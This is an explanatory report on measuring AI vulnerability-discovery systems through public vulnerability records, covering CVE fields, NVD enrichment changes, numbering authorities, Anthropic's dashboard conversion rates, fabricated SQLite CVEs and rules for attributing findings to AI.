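# Evaluating AI Vulnerability Discovery with Public Vulnerability Databases

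## Public vulnerability records and the AI systems measured with them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, such as by running their own code on someone else's machine. AI systems now find vulnerabilities in real software, including zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers did not yet know about. The companies that build these systems publish large totals. AISLE (2026), which sells an AI security tool, said in July 2026 that its researchers had disclosed hundreds of vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of its findings. On November 2, 2026, the dashboard showed that it had sent 5,087 findings to software maintainers.

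Company totals are a poor guide to which of two AI systems is better at finding vulnerabilities, even when each has hundreds of discoveries, because each company chooses its own unit of counting. Of Anthropic's 5,087 findings, 3,225 went straight from the company to maintainers, and the dashboard carries a warning that these may contain false positives. Only 733 advisories had an identifier in a public database. Those identifiers are the natural starting point for a comparison, because in most cases someone other than the finder had to accept the flaw as real before it received one.

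The main source of identifiers is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which dates from 1999. It gives each publicly known flaw a standard name, so that software companies, governments and researchers can tell when they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a US research organisation, runs it under contract to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The program wasn't designed to measure how well people or AI systems find flaws. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security described CVE as a system for solving a naming problem, and warned against treating the total number of records as a measure of risk. The total is also hard to use as a measure of skill. False reports normally don't become records, so the records can't be used to calculate a system's precision (the share of its reported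 findings that are real). They can't be used to calculate recall (the share of the vulnerabilities present that the system finds) either, because they leave out flaws that nobody has found. The records do provide a partial list of successes, with some details about each.

### One record, field by field

CVE-2026-4747 is a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker run code on a machine over a network (remote code execution). It was found through Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, searched the CVE List in the programme's first months. He found 40 records possibly linked to Anthropic's researchers but could tie only CVE-2026-4747 directly to Glasswing, according to a daily.dev summary of The Register's reporting.

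The identifier consists of a year and a serial number. The year does not show how old the bug is. Glasswing also found a flaw in OpenBSD that had been there for 27 years. Each identifier is supposed to stand for one vulnerability, but some records cover several. The program's board discussed this on September 2, 2026, and its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) set out a plan to change the relevant "SHOULD" in the rules to "MUST". Until that change takes effect, the number of records only approximates the number of flaws.

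A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) writes the record. CNAs are organisations that the program allows to issue identifiers within a stated scope, and they include software vendors, research groups and national agencies. Syed (2026), in *Never Emitted*, sets out which parts of a published record the CNA must fill in. Three are compulsory:

- `affected` names the product and versions, here FreeBSD. Any count of how many projects a system has found flaws in depends on this field.
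- `descriptions` holds a plain-text account of the flaw.
- `references` links to further material, usually the maintainer's advisory or the fix.

Three more are optional, and they happen to be the ones that an evaluation of AI systems needs most:

- `metrics` holds the severity score, normally under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores run from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or above is High, and 9 or above is Critical.
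- `problemTypes` holds the type of flaw, as an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard hierarchical list. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89.
- `credits` names whoever found, reported or fixed the flaw. Each entry pairs a name with a role such as finder, reporter, coordinator or remediation developer.

To see whether a finding like CVE-2026-4747 is credited to an AI system, one would look for "Claude" or "Anthropic" in the record's `credits` field. The Apache record CVE-2024-56512, an ordinary human case, lists the name Matt Gilman and the role "finder". But the name is free text, so a CNA could also enter a company, a model, or an engineer who used the model and didn't mention it. Only 46.9% of the 4,889 published records in Syed's census had a credits field.

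### What the other databases add

Most people who use CVE records read copies to which another organisation has added information. Copying sometimes also loses information from the original record.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every published CVE record and has traditionally added CVSS scores, CWE types and standard product names, a process NIST calls enrichment. Most security scanners use the NVD's copy of the records, but its format has no field for credits. Syed traced 43 credited records from the CVE List to the NVD and found the finder's name in none of the NVD entries. A study that downloads only the NVD therefore gets data on severity and type that is, or used to be, better than the CVE List's, but it doesn't get the finders' names.

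The GitHub Advisory Database covers open-source packages and gives each advisory a GHSA identifier, often alongside a CVE number. Reviewed advisories can credit people by GitHub account, and GitHub displays a credit only after the person accepts it. These credits make the database useful for identifying who found a vulnerability. GitHub is also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), but it omits the credits from the CVE records it writes, so anyone who wants them has to check the advisory.

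Two further lists, one kept by CISA and the other by VulnCheck, record known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. CISA set up its catalog under a 2021 directive that gave federal agencies fixed deadlines for patching. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, CISA revoked that directive in June 2026. KEV status is now one of four factors in deciding how urgently an agency must patch, along with how exposed the system is, whether an attack can be automated, and how much damage it could do. Evaluators of an AI system can treat a KEV listing as evidence that an attacker thought the flaw was worth using. The lack of a listing is much weaker evidence that a flaw is unimportant, because a zero-day that maintainers fix before any attacker learns of it would not normally appear on either list.

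### What NIST stopped filling in

Until April 2026, someone comparing the severity of two systems' findings could rely on NIST. NVD analysts were supposed to fill in whatever the CNA had left blank, and NIST gave its own severity score even when the CNA had already given one. NIST had been behind on this work since early 2024, but it still intended to analyze every record.

NIST (2026) stopped aiming to enrich every record on April 15, 2026, citing growth in submissions that outpaced its work even in a record year, when it enriched nearly 42,000 entries. It now enriches records that meet its priority criteria, which are meant to select flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact. The rest still appear in the NVD, labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also stopped routinely adding a second severity score where the CNA had supplied one, and moved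 its backlog of records from before March 1, 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Flaws in CISA's KEV catalog were never in the backlog, because NIST has always enriched those first. Users can request enrichment of particular records by email, but this is of little use to someone studying several hundred flaws.

This distorts comparisons more than the same number of randomly missing fields would. The blanks should fall mostly on less widely used software, so an AI system that searches many small projects will probably have more unscored findings than one aimed at operating systems and browsers. An average severity over the scored records would then leave out a different share of each system's findings. More organisations also now assign the scores that do exist. CVSS scores from different CNAs reflect each organisation's habits, and the NVD no longer routinely adds its own score to show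 how far they differ. Comparisons over time have a similar problem, since a fall in average severity after April 2026 could come from the change of scorer.

Many CNAs fill the gap themselves. The CVE Program keeps a recognition list of CNAs that supply enrichment data in their own records, and its *CVE Announce* (2026) listed 261 in May. That is roughly half of the 543 CNAs that Syed reports for late August, but it doesn't show what share of records have enrichment data. CISA also publishes enrichment data through a service called Vulnrichment. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NIST asked the public in August 2026 for ideas on modernising the NVD with AI-powered vulnerability research in mind. For now, the safest course is to report the share of blank fields next to any average.

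### Who may issue a record

The company whose AI finds a vulnerability usually doesn't assign its CVE identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the CNA with the most appropriate scope should have the first opportunity to assign one, and that CNA is often the product's supplier. Linux and Apache, for example, both issue CVE records for their own software. If an AI system finds a bug in the Linux kernel, the kernel's CNA decides whether to issue a record, how to describe the bug, and whether to add a severity, type or credit. Two equally good systems could therefore look quite different in CVE records if one worked mostly on projects whose CNAs fill in the optional fields.

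AI companies began to gain the authority to number vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026. AISLE became a CNA on July 22, at first only for flaws in its own products, while flaws it found in other projects still went through those projects' CNAs. On August 26, AISLE (2026) announced a wider scope under ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which oversees a group of European CNAs. AISLE can now also number flaws it discovers in third-party software, provided that no other CNA has more specific coverage. Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, according to Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. Neither designation lets a company override a supplier that is itself a CNA, so the kernel project still controls its own records.

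The program is also piloting a role for the largest AI laboratories. Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) describes it as letting selected AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find with their own models. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for an initial six months and strictly limits which flaws a laboratory may cover. A laboratory may not assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the laboratory must first try to work with that one. Otherwise, it must tell the supplier that the supplier can choose a CNA, and it may publish a record itself if no other CNA has done so within 72 hours. Each record needs reproducible evidence, human validation and a complete CWE mapping.

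The CWE requirement helps anyone studying types of flaw, at least for the records the pilot covers. The wider shift has more mixed effects. A CNA that numbers its own discoveries writes the description and the credit, and since April its severity score may be the only one the record ever gets. An AI company that does this is writing part of the evidence on which outsiders will judge its product. Its records should be much easier to attribute, but their severity scores deserve more caution than those from an unconnected maintainer. The board seems aware that some of this needs attention. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 19 reaffirm that the pilot works within the existing rules, and record that the board set up a small group to review scope, duplicate findings and credit.

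### Specialised tools and frontier systems

Two kinds of system compete for these credits. The first is the specialised tool, a product built to find vulnerabilities. One example is AISLE's platform, which also writes patches for the vulnerabilities it finds. Another is XBOW, an automated penetration tester (a system that attacks software, with permission, to expose its weaknesses). These tools usually consist of one or more models and a harness that selects which code to read, runs other programs and checks candidate findings before anyone sees them.

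Frontier systems are the leading laboratories' general-purpose models when used for vulnerability discovery. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also belongs in this category, although its name suggests a specialized model. R&D World reported that both companies restricted these models to approved security partners in the spring of 2026.

Security companies and AI laboratories both have clever harnesses and clever models. The companies build on the laboratories' models, and the laboratories encourage this. In August 2026, Anthropic made a later model, Mythos 5, available through integrations with its cybersecurity partners (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). In October, it launched a programme that combines Claude models and Anthropic's engineers with security firms' expertise to protect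 critical infrastructure (Johnson, *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*, 2026).

Frontier laboratories also make their own tools. Anthropic sells a security product called Claude Security and has built OSS Scanner, a vulnerability-finding tool. According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), OSS Scanner sends model-generated bug reports to open-source projects that opt in, with no human review beforehand.

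People who handle the resulting reports think the harness matters a lot. At the CVE Program's July forum, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that effectiveness depends heavily on the harness, context and workflow around a model, and Ken Williams of Broadcom made a similar point about false positives. Both were giving opinions based on experience, and neither presented a controlled test to show how much of any result is due to the model.

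A comparison between AISLE and Mythos Preview therefore also compares their harnesses, teams and choices of targets, not only their models. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, but that number also reflected Mozilla's engineers and their knowledge of the browser. CVE records have no standard field for any of these factors. Readers can't tell from a credit to AISLE which model read the code, or from a credit to Claude how much human work was involved, which could range from writing a single prompt to months of work by a partner's security team.

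## From suspected bug to published record

Most of the suspected bugs that an AI system finds in code never become CVE records. A suspected bug that becomes a record goes through seven stages. The system produces a candidate, someone validates it, someone reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers decide whether they agree, they ship a fix, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns an identifier, and the CNA publishes the record. The order can vary. A CNA can assign an identifier before a fix exists, and some fixes ship without an identifier. Findings drop out at every stage, but many others are still waiting, and an outsider often can't tell which are which.

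Anthropic publishes counts for most of these stages, so its findings are a convenient case to follow.

### Candidates and validation

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce the candidates, decide which bugs are real and how severe they are, and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

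Other organisations put more of the checking into the harness. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one that writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and dismisses whatever it can't reproduce. Mozilla had earlier used GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code without running it, but this produced too many false positives to scale up. So two systems that find the same bugs can have very different candidate counts, depending on how many suspected bugs their harnesses discard before the count.

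The denominators of the percentages that companies publish for this stage are easy to misread. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6%. This percentage estimates precision only for the candidates that the model rated high or critical and that someone had reviewed, which were 28% of the high-rated candidates and under 8% of all candidates. If the firms reviewed the most convincing candidates first, the rate for the rest would be lower.

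The same reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 candidates and projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This projection assumes that the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones.

Anthropic's dashboard has a similar rate for findings of every severity, which was 90.8% in May and 94.2% in November. The denominator is everything the firms reviewed. The numerator includes duplicates of known bugs, and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against. A maintainer might not accept either kind as a new vulnerability, so the rate probably overstates the share of reports a maintainer would find useful.

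### What maintainers do with a report

Anthropic reports findings to maintainers either after a firm's review or directly. By November 2, it had sent 1,862 reports after review, equal to 31% of the findings the firms had confirmed. It attributes the backlog of confirmed but unreported bugs to limited capacity. It sent the other 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, without a firm's review, so the 94.2% doesn't cover them. In May, Anthropic labelled this direct route "at their request", meaning the maintainers' request. The November edition drops that phrase from the label and gives such requests as only one of the reasons for reporting directly.

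A maintainer may conclude that a reported bug isn't real or isn't a vulnerability. Someone else may also have reported or fixed it first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the dashboard's accompanying public ledger about five months into the project and found 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He expects more such cases as unreported findings age.

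Duplicate reports should become more common as more AI systems search the same code. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research by researchers at NIST and two universities, cites an older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. It also describes a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. All three reports were valid, but one flaw should produce only one CVE record. When several systems can find a bug, the credit on its record partly reflects who reported it first.

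How long a fix takes depends heavily on who owns the code. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a bug. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team was much faster in 2026, with medians of 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

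Anthropic's May update reports an even shorter average of two weeks to fix a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported, and Project Glasswing was less than seven weeks old, so slow fixes had little chance of being counted in that average.

### The disclosure window

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the maintainer about a flaw and allows a fixed period for a fix before making the flaw public. Anthropic allows 90 days for reports sent in 2026. If the maintainer ships a patch sooner, Anthropic waits around 45 days after the patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If a patch ships on day 80, the full details may appear only around day 125, although the maintainer's CNA can publish a brief CVE record earlier.

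These periods will soon shrink. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced deadlines of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, starting with reports sent on January 1, 2027. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension on request if the maintainer is making progress. Anthropic will also cut the wait after a patch from 45 days to 30 and bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence from a maintainer instead of 30, according to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. Anthropic is making the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while it is still secret, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

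Other finders follow different rules:

- Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, as Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reported.
- The specialised-tool company depthfirst gives vendors 90 days and has a human engineer verify every report it volunteers to open-source projects, according to depthfirst's *Our Approach to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.
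- OpenAI usually discloses a flaw publicly only after the vendor or maintainer consents, so some of its findings could stay private indefinitely.

These policies affect any count made on a given date. A company with a 30-day deadline will have more public findings than an equally good one with a 90-day deadline, at least for a while. Anthropic's count could also jump in early 2027 without any change in its models. IT之家 reported that Anthropic will give maintainers 30 more days on overdue reports of serious flaws, and will start publishing those that remain unfixed on January 1.

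### Anthropic's conversion rates

The table sets the first edition of Anthropic's dashboard beside the November one. Each percentage uses the denominator named in its row.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by a firm, as a share of candidates | 1,900 (8.3%) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed, as a share of reviewed | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
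| Reported after review, as a share of confirmed | 467 (27.1%) | 1,862 (31.0%) |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports, as a share of candidates | 1,596 (6.9%) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Acknowledged, as a share of all reports | 1,451 (90.9%) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched, as a share of all reports | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) |
| Identifiers | 88 | 733 (230 CVE, 503 GHSA) |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the May counts cover only Mythos Preview, while the November counts include other Claude models. Anthropic also revised some totals downwards. Three fell between the October and November editions because it stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to duplicate its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn.

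At least 3,491 of the 5,087 reports went out after the May edition, and any sent after August 4 were still inside the 90-day window on November 2, so the low patched share mostly doesn't reflect rejections. "Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer responded. The acknowledged share fell from 91% to 71%, which could mean that maintainers are overloaded or simply that many of the reports are recent. Measuring a proper conversion rate would require following all the reports from one month until each had an outcome.

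The last row changed meaning between editions. In May, it counted patched findings with an identifier, which were 88 of the 97 patched findings, or 91%. The November figure of 733 counts every identifier, whether or not a patch exists, and one finding can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory. Dividing 733 by 629 therefore gives 117%, which isn't a conversion rate. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some ship a fix without one.

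A CVE identifier can be assigned before its record is public. Of the 230 CVE identifiers, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 as publicly available on November 2. The others belonged to findings still in their disclosure window or to records the CNA hadn't published. Someone relying on that list would see one CVE record for every 54 reports, or one for every 400 candidates.

Outsiders can check some of this against the ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they haven't changed. A match doesn't show that the bug is real, and it isn't firm evidence of when Anthropic found it, because the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash.

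Garrity checked the ledger and found several mismatches. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched when the ledger showed 202 as fixed, and Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70 entries when the main ledger had 82. He also counted 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claimed true-positive rate. The mismatches are a good reason to be wary of any single total. The withdrawals are weaker evidence, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and has to issue a new hash. Its later removal of duplicates suggests that its totals were too high, but a duplicate can still be a real bug.

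### How much gets fixed, by programme

Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that led to fixes across nine programmes. Some of these predate AI discovery. Project Zero's figures cover 2019 to 2021, and OSS-Fuzz and syzbot rely on fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. Big Sleep is Google's AI agent, and Patch the Planet is a programme run by the security company Trail of Bits.

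| Programme | Date of count | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero | February 2022 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
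| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

(The split between Anthropic's two routes differs by nine reports from the November dashboard, but the totals are the same.)

Lbath and colleagues warn that the way of sending reports can't by itself explain the gaps between programmes, because the programmes differ in targets, validity, severity and age. The gaps are therefore not enough to show that Big Sleep is far more accurate than the others, or that a firm's review makes a report five times as likely to lead to a fix. In the two Anthropic rows, for example, the firms' route gives priority to critical- and high-severity findings, which maintainers have more reason to fix quickly, so severity could account for some of the difference.

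XBOW's row shows how much the fixed share can differ from precision. XBOW uses the platform HackerOne to send many of its findings to bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. By June 2025, those programmes had closed 886 of its 1,060 reports and judged 72% of the closed reports genuine, or roughly 640, but only 130 reports had led to a fix. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the 72% measures the tool and its reviewers together.

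Maintainers also fixed only a small share of bulk reports before AI discovery. Linux kernel maintainers fixed 26% of syzbot's reports within 90 days, about the same share as for Anthropic's firm-reviewed findings. Big Sleep sent only 87 reports, and Lbath and colleagues class it with Project Zero as a curated programme.

### Why one record is not one bug

The 271 Firefox 150 vulnerabilities that Mozilla credited to Mythos Preview share three CVE identifiers, an average of about 90 per identifier. Mozilla combines bugs found by its own staff into "rollup" records, and Firefox 150 had three: CVE-2026-6784 covers 154 bugs, CVE-2026-6785 covers 55 and CVE-2026-6786 covers 107. These add up to 316 rather than 271 because Mozilla's security team also uses fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. The other 45 bugs are too few to fill even the smallest rollup, so all three must include some of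 the 271.

A search for "Claude" would miss all three rollups, because the Firefox 150 advisory from Mozilla (2026) names Mozilla's engineers and its fuzzing team as their reporters. The search would find CVE-2026-6746, CVE-2026-6757 and CVE-2026-6758, which name seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". Anthropic had sent Mozilla those three bugs a couple of months earlier, separately from the 271, and Mozilla gave each its own identifier, as it normally does for outside reports. Anthropic's models found both sets of bugs, but the first three got a record each while the 271 shared three records, because Anthropic was running the model for the first set and Mozilla for the second.

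A single finding can also have more than one CVE record. The 95 public CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard cover 91 findings, because four findings have two records each. One of the four is an integer overflow in open62541 that appears as both CVE-2026-63559 and CVE-2026-65423.

Many real flaws get no public record. Mozilla notes that some browser makers don't create CVE identifiers for problems they find internally. Flaws found through private bug bounties can also go unrecorded. A company that learns of a flaw in its own website can fix it and pay the finder without publishing anything, since its customers have no update to install. XBOW's bounty work may therefore include many genuine findings that a count of CVE records would miss. The totals for individual systems, covered later, all have this problem.

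### Records of flaws that do not exist

In late July 2026, CVE records began to appear for serious flaws in SQLite, a widely used database library. They cited advisories in a newly created GitHub repository. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026), a researcher at the security company JFrog, concluded that 54 of the 55 advisories from that GitHub account were complete fabrications. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified. Several dozen of the 55 had CVE numbers by then, though not all had become public records.

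Berger checked six of the SQLite claims in detail. One pointed to lines 3555 and 3575 of a source file that is 2,706 lines long in the version named. Another described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the relevant file hadn't changed since 3.51.2. JFrog also ran the supplied attack code against official SQLite builds with a tool that detects memory errors, and nothing crashed. Berger adds that an AI-text detector flagged the advisories, but this is much weaker evidence because people also use AI to write up real bugs.

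The invented flaws had severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8 in the NVD, and Red Hat at first gave one a 10.0. A high score evidently doesn't mean anyone has reproduced the bug.

MITRE, acting as the CNA, had issued these identifiers. Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE did not try to contact the project. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other CNAs that number flaws in other people's software trust the requester to have verified the claim, often because they lack the money or the software to check it themselves. A CVE record is therefore better evidence of a real flaw when the software's own maintainers issued it or published a matching advisory.

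MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on July 31, within days of publication. A copy of the CVE List downloaded that week could still contain the false records, so a study should use a recent copy and leave out rejected entries. An invented flaw could last much longer in an obscure library, which attracts less attention from security analysts than SQLite does. SQLite could control its own identifiers by becoming a CNA, but when a forum user suggested this, Hipp looked at the steps and replied, "I think I have enough process in my life already".

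## Attributing a vulnerability to an AI system

Once a real flaw has a CVE record, anyone comparing AI systems still has to decide which system found it, if any did. The CVE format has no field that states whether AI was involved, so researchers infer it from four kinds of evidence. An evaluator can check them in this order, stop at the first that applies, and write down which one it was:

1. The system rule: the record's credit names an AI system. The FreeBSD record CVE-2026-4747, for example, credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic".
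2. The company rule: the credit names a company that operates an AI system, but not the system. The record CVE-2026-5194, for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, credits "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic".
3. The list rule: the company behind the system claims the record in a list that it publishes, such as Anthropic's dashboard.
4. The statement rule: the researcher says somewhere else, such as in a blog post, that AI helped.

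The evidence is ordered from easiest to hardest to collect, not from strongest to weakest. A researcher's own account often explains what the AI did much better than a credit does, but nobody can search all such accounts systematically.

### One ActiveMQ flaw under the four rules

CVE-2026-34197 is a useful test case because its finder explained how he found it. Naveen Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3.ai, discovered the flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs. The flaw was 13 years old and let an attacker run code without logging in. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes Sunkavally as saying that he always has Claude take a first pass over source code, with light prompting and a running target on which it can test its findings. He thinks much of what Claude finds isn't worth reporting, but a couple of basic prompts were enough to find this flaw. He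 described the result as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human".

The percentage is only an impression, but Sunkavally was in the best position to form one and had no obvious reason to play down his own part. Whether the flaw counts as an AI discovery still depends on the rule:

- Under the system rule, it probably doesn't count. In mid-April 2026, Garrity searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" on behalf of VulnCheck, and the ActiveMQ flaw isn't among the 40 records he listed as crediting Anthropic or its collaborators. The credit could name Claude without naming Anthropic. But Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells software supply-chain security, lists the flaw under "AI-assisted, human-filed".
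- Under the company rule, it depends on which companies the evaluator looks for. Sonatype includes Horizon3.ai among eight active AI programmes, so a credit that gave Sunkavally's employer would be enough. It wouldn't be enough for someone who looks only for the AI laboratories.
- Under the list rule, it doesn't count as Anthropic's. Anthropic's dashboard covers the findings that Anthropic itself handles, and Sunkavally was using Claude at another company.
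- Under the statement rule, it counts.

Sonatype does count the flaw, because its definition accepts an authoritative disclosure post as evidence. This depends on someone reading Sunkavally's post, which was fairly likely here because attackers later exploited the flaw and CISA added it to its KEV catalog. A similar post about a minor bug in a small library could easily go unnoticed.

### What real credits look like

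Garrity built VulnCheck's tracker because neither the Glasswing announcement nor Anthropic's published advisories gave a full list of CVE records. His search for "Anthropic" returned 75 records. He read each one and found that 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations with them. Counting every search result would therefore have almost doubled the total.

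The other 40 records use five different credits:

| Credit | Records | Names Claude | Names Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" (Firefox) | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" (wolfSSL, NGINX) | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" (FreeBSD) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" (wolfSSL) | 1 | No | Yes |
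| Two people from AISLE and one from Anthropic (OpenSSL) | 1 | No | Yes |

(Calif.io is an independent security firm that ran a "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs". Garrity's summary assigns it ten records, but only nine of the credits he lists mention it.)

The system rule gives Anthropic 38 of these records and the company rule adds only two, but the choice of rule could matter much more for AISLE. The OpenSSL record, CVE-2026-28386, credits Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout, each followed by "(Aisle Research)", and doesn't mention AISLE's platform. If most of AISLE's credits look like this, AISLE would score close to zero under the system rule, however many flaws its platform found. Using only the system rule to compare specialised tools with frontier systems would then mostly measure how each company words its credits.

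The list rule also has gaps. In June 2026, VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic's ledger didn't link its findings to CVE or GHSA identifiers, which made it nearly useless for attributing records. Anthropic has since added identifiers, but its list still looks incomplete. By July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) had traced 126 published CVE records to Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic's dashboard listed only 95 public ones in November. Unless some of Garrity's attributions are wrong, at least 31 of those records were missing from Anthropic's list.

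### A count across the whole CVE List

Lbath and colleagues applied a single rule to every CVE record. They counted an AI system as the finder if the record's credit, or a list published by a laboratory or vendor, named a system based on a large language model (LLM) or the system's operator. This rule combines the system, company and list rules but leaves out the statement rule. They found 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 records made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all CVE records in each quarter.

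The word "operator" is open to interpretation. Sunkavally operated Claude in the ordinary sense, so a literal reader would count the ActiveMQ flaw if its record credits him by name. But nobody could tell from the record alone that he used Claude. In practice, the rule works for operators already known to use AI, such as AISLE.

Lbath and colleagues call their count a lower bound because most records don't name the tool behind the finding. Only about 38,600 (43%) of the 89,749 records published from January to October 2026 name a finder at all. Even if all 2,290 AI-attributed records were among those 38,600, they would make up only about 6%. The true share is probably a little lower, since some of the 2,290 may come from company lists and credit no one.

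The 6% is not a reliable estimate for the 57% of records without credits. Whether a record has a credit depends mainly on which CNA wrote it, and the CNAs that omit credits cover very different software from those that include them. The 6% also underestimates AI use among the credited records, because it leaves out everyone who used AI but credited only themselves.

The AI-attributed share stayed almost flat during 2026, even though monthly published CVE records rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. If AI discovery caused most of that rise and finders credited AI consistently, the share should have climbed. So either something else caused much of the rise, or finders did not credit AI for many of the additional vulnerabilities it found. The second explanation seems at least partly right. A vendor that finds a bug in its own code has little reason to credit a tool, and the records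 that vendors and projects issue for their own software grew 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for records from third-party issuers.

2,290 is a lower bound only if the rule's omissions outnumber its false positives. There must be some false positives, because the rule also counts bugs that AI company employees found by hand. But it would take a great many to offset what is missing from the records of GitHub, Microsoft and Linux alone.

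### The credits missing from GitHub's records

Syed measured how consistently GitHub leaves credits out of the CVE records it writes. On August 26, 2026, Syed collected reviewed GitHub advisories that had a CVE number and publicly credited at least one person or organisation, using one query for each half-year since January 2024. GitHub returns the newest advisories first, and Syed took at most three pages of results per query, so the sample is concentrated in six clusters, each spanning 4 to 18 days.

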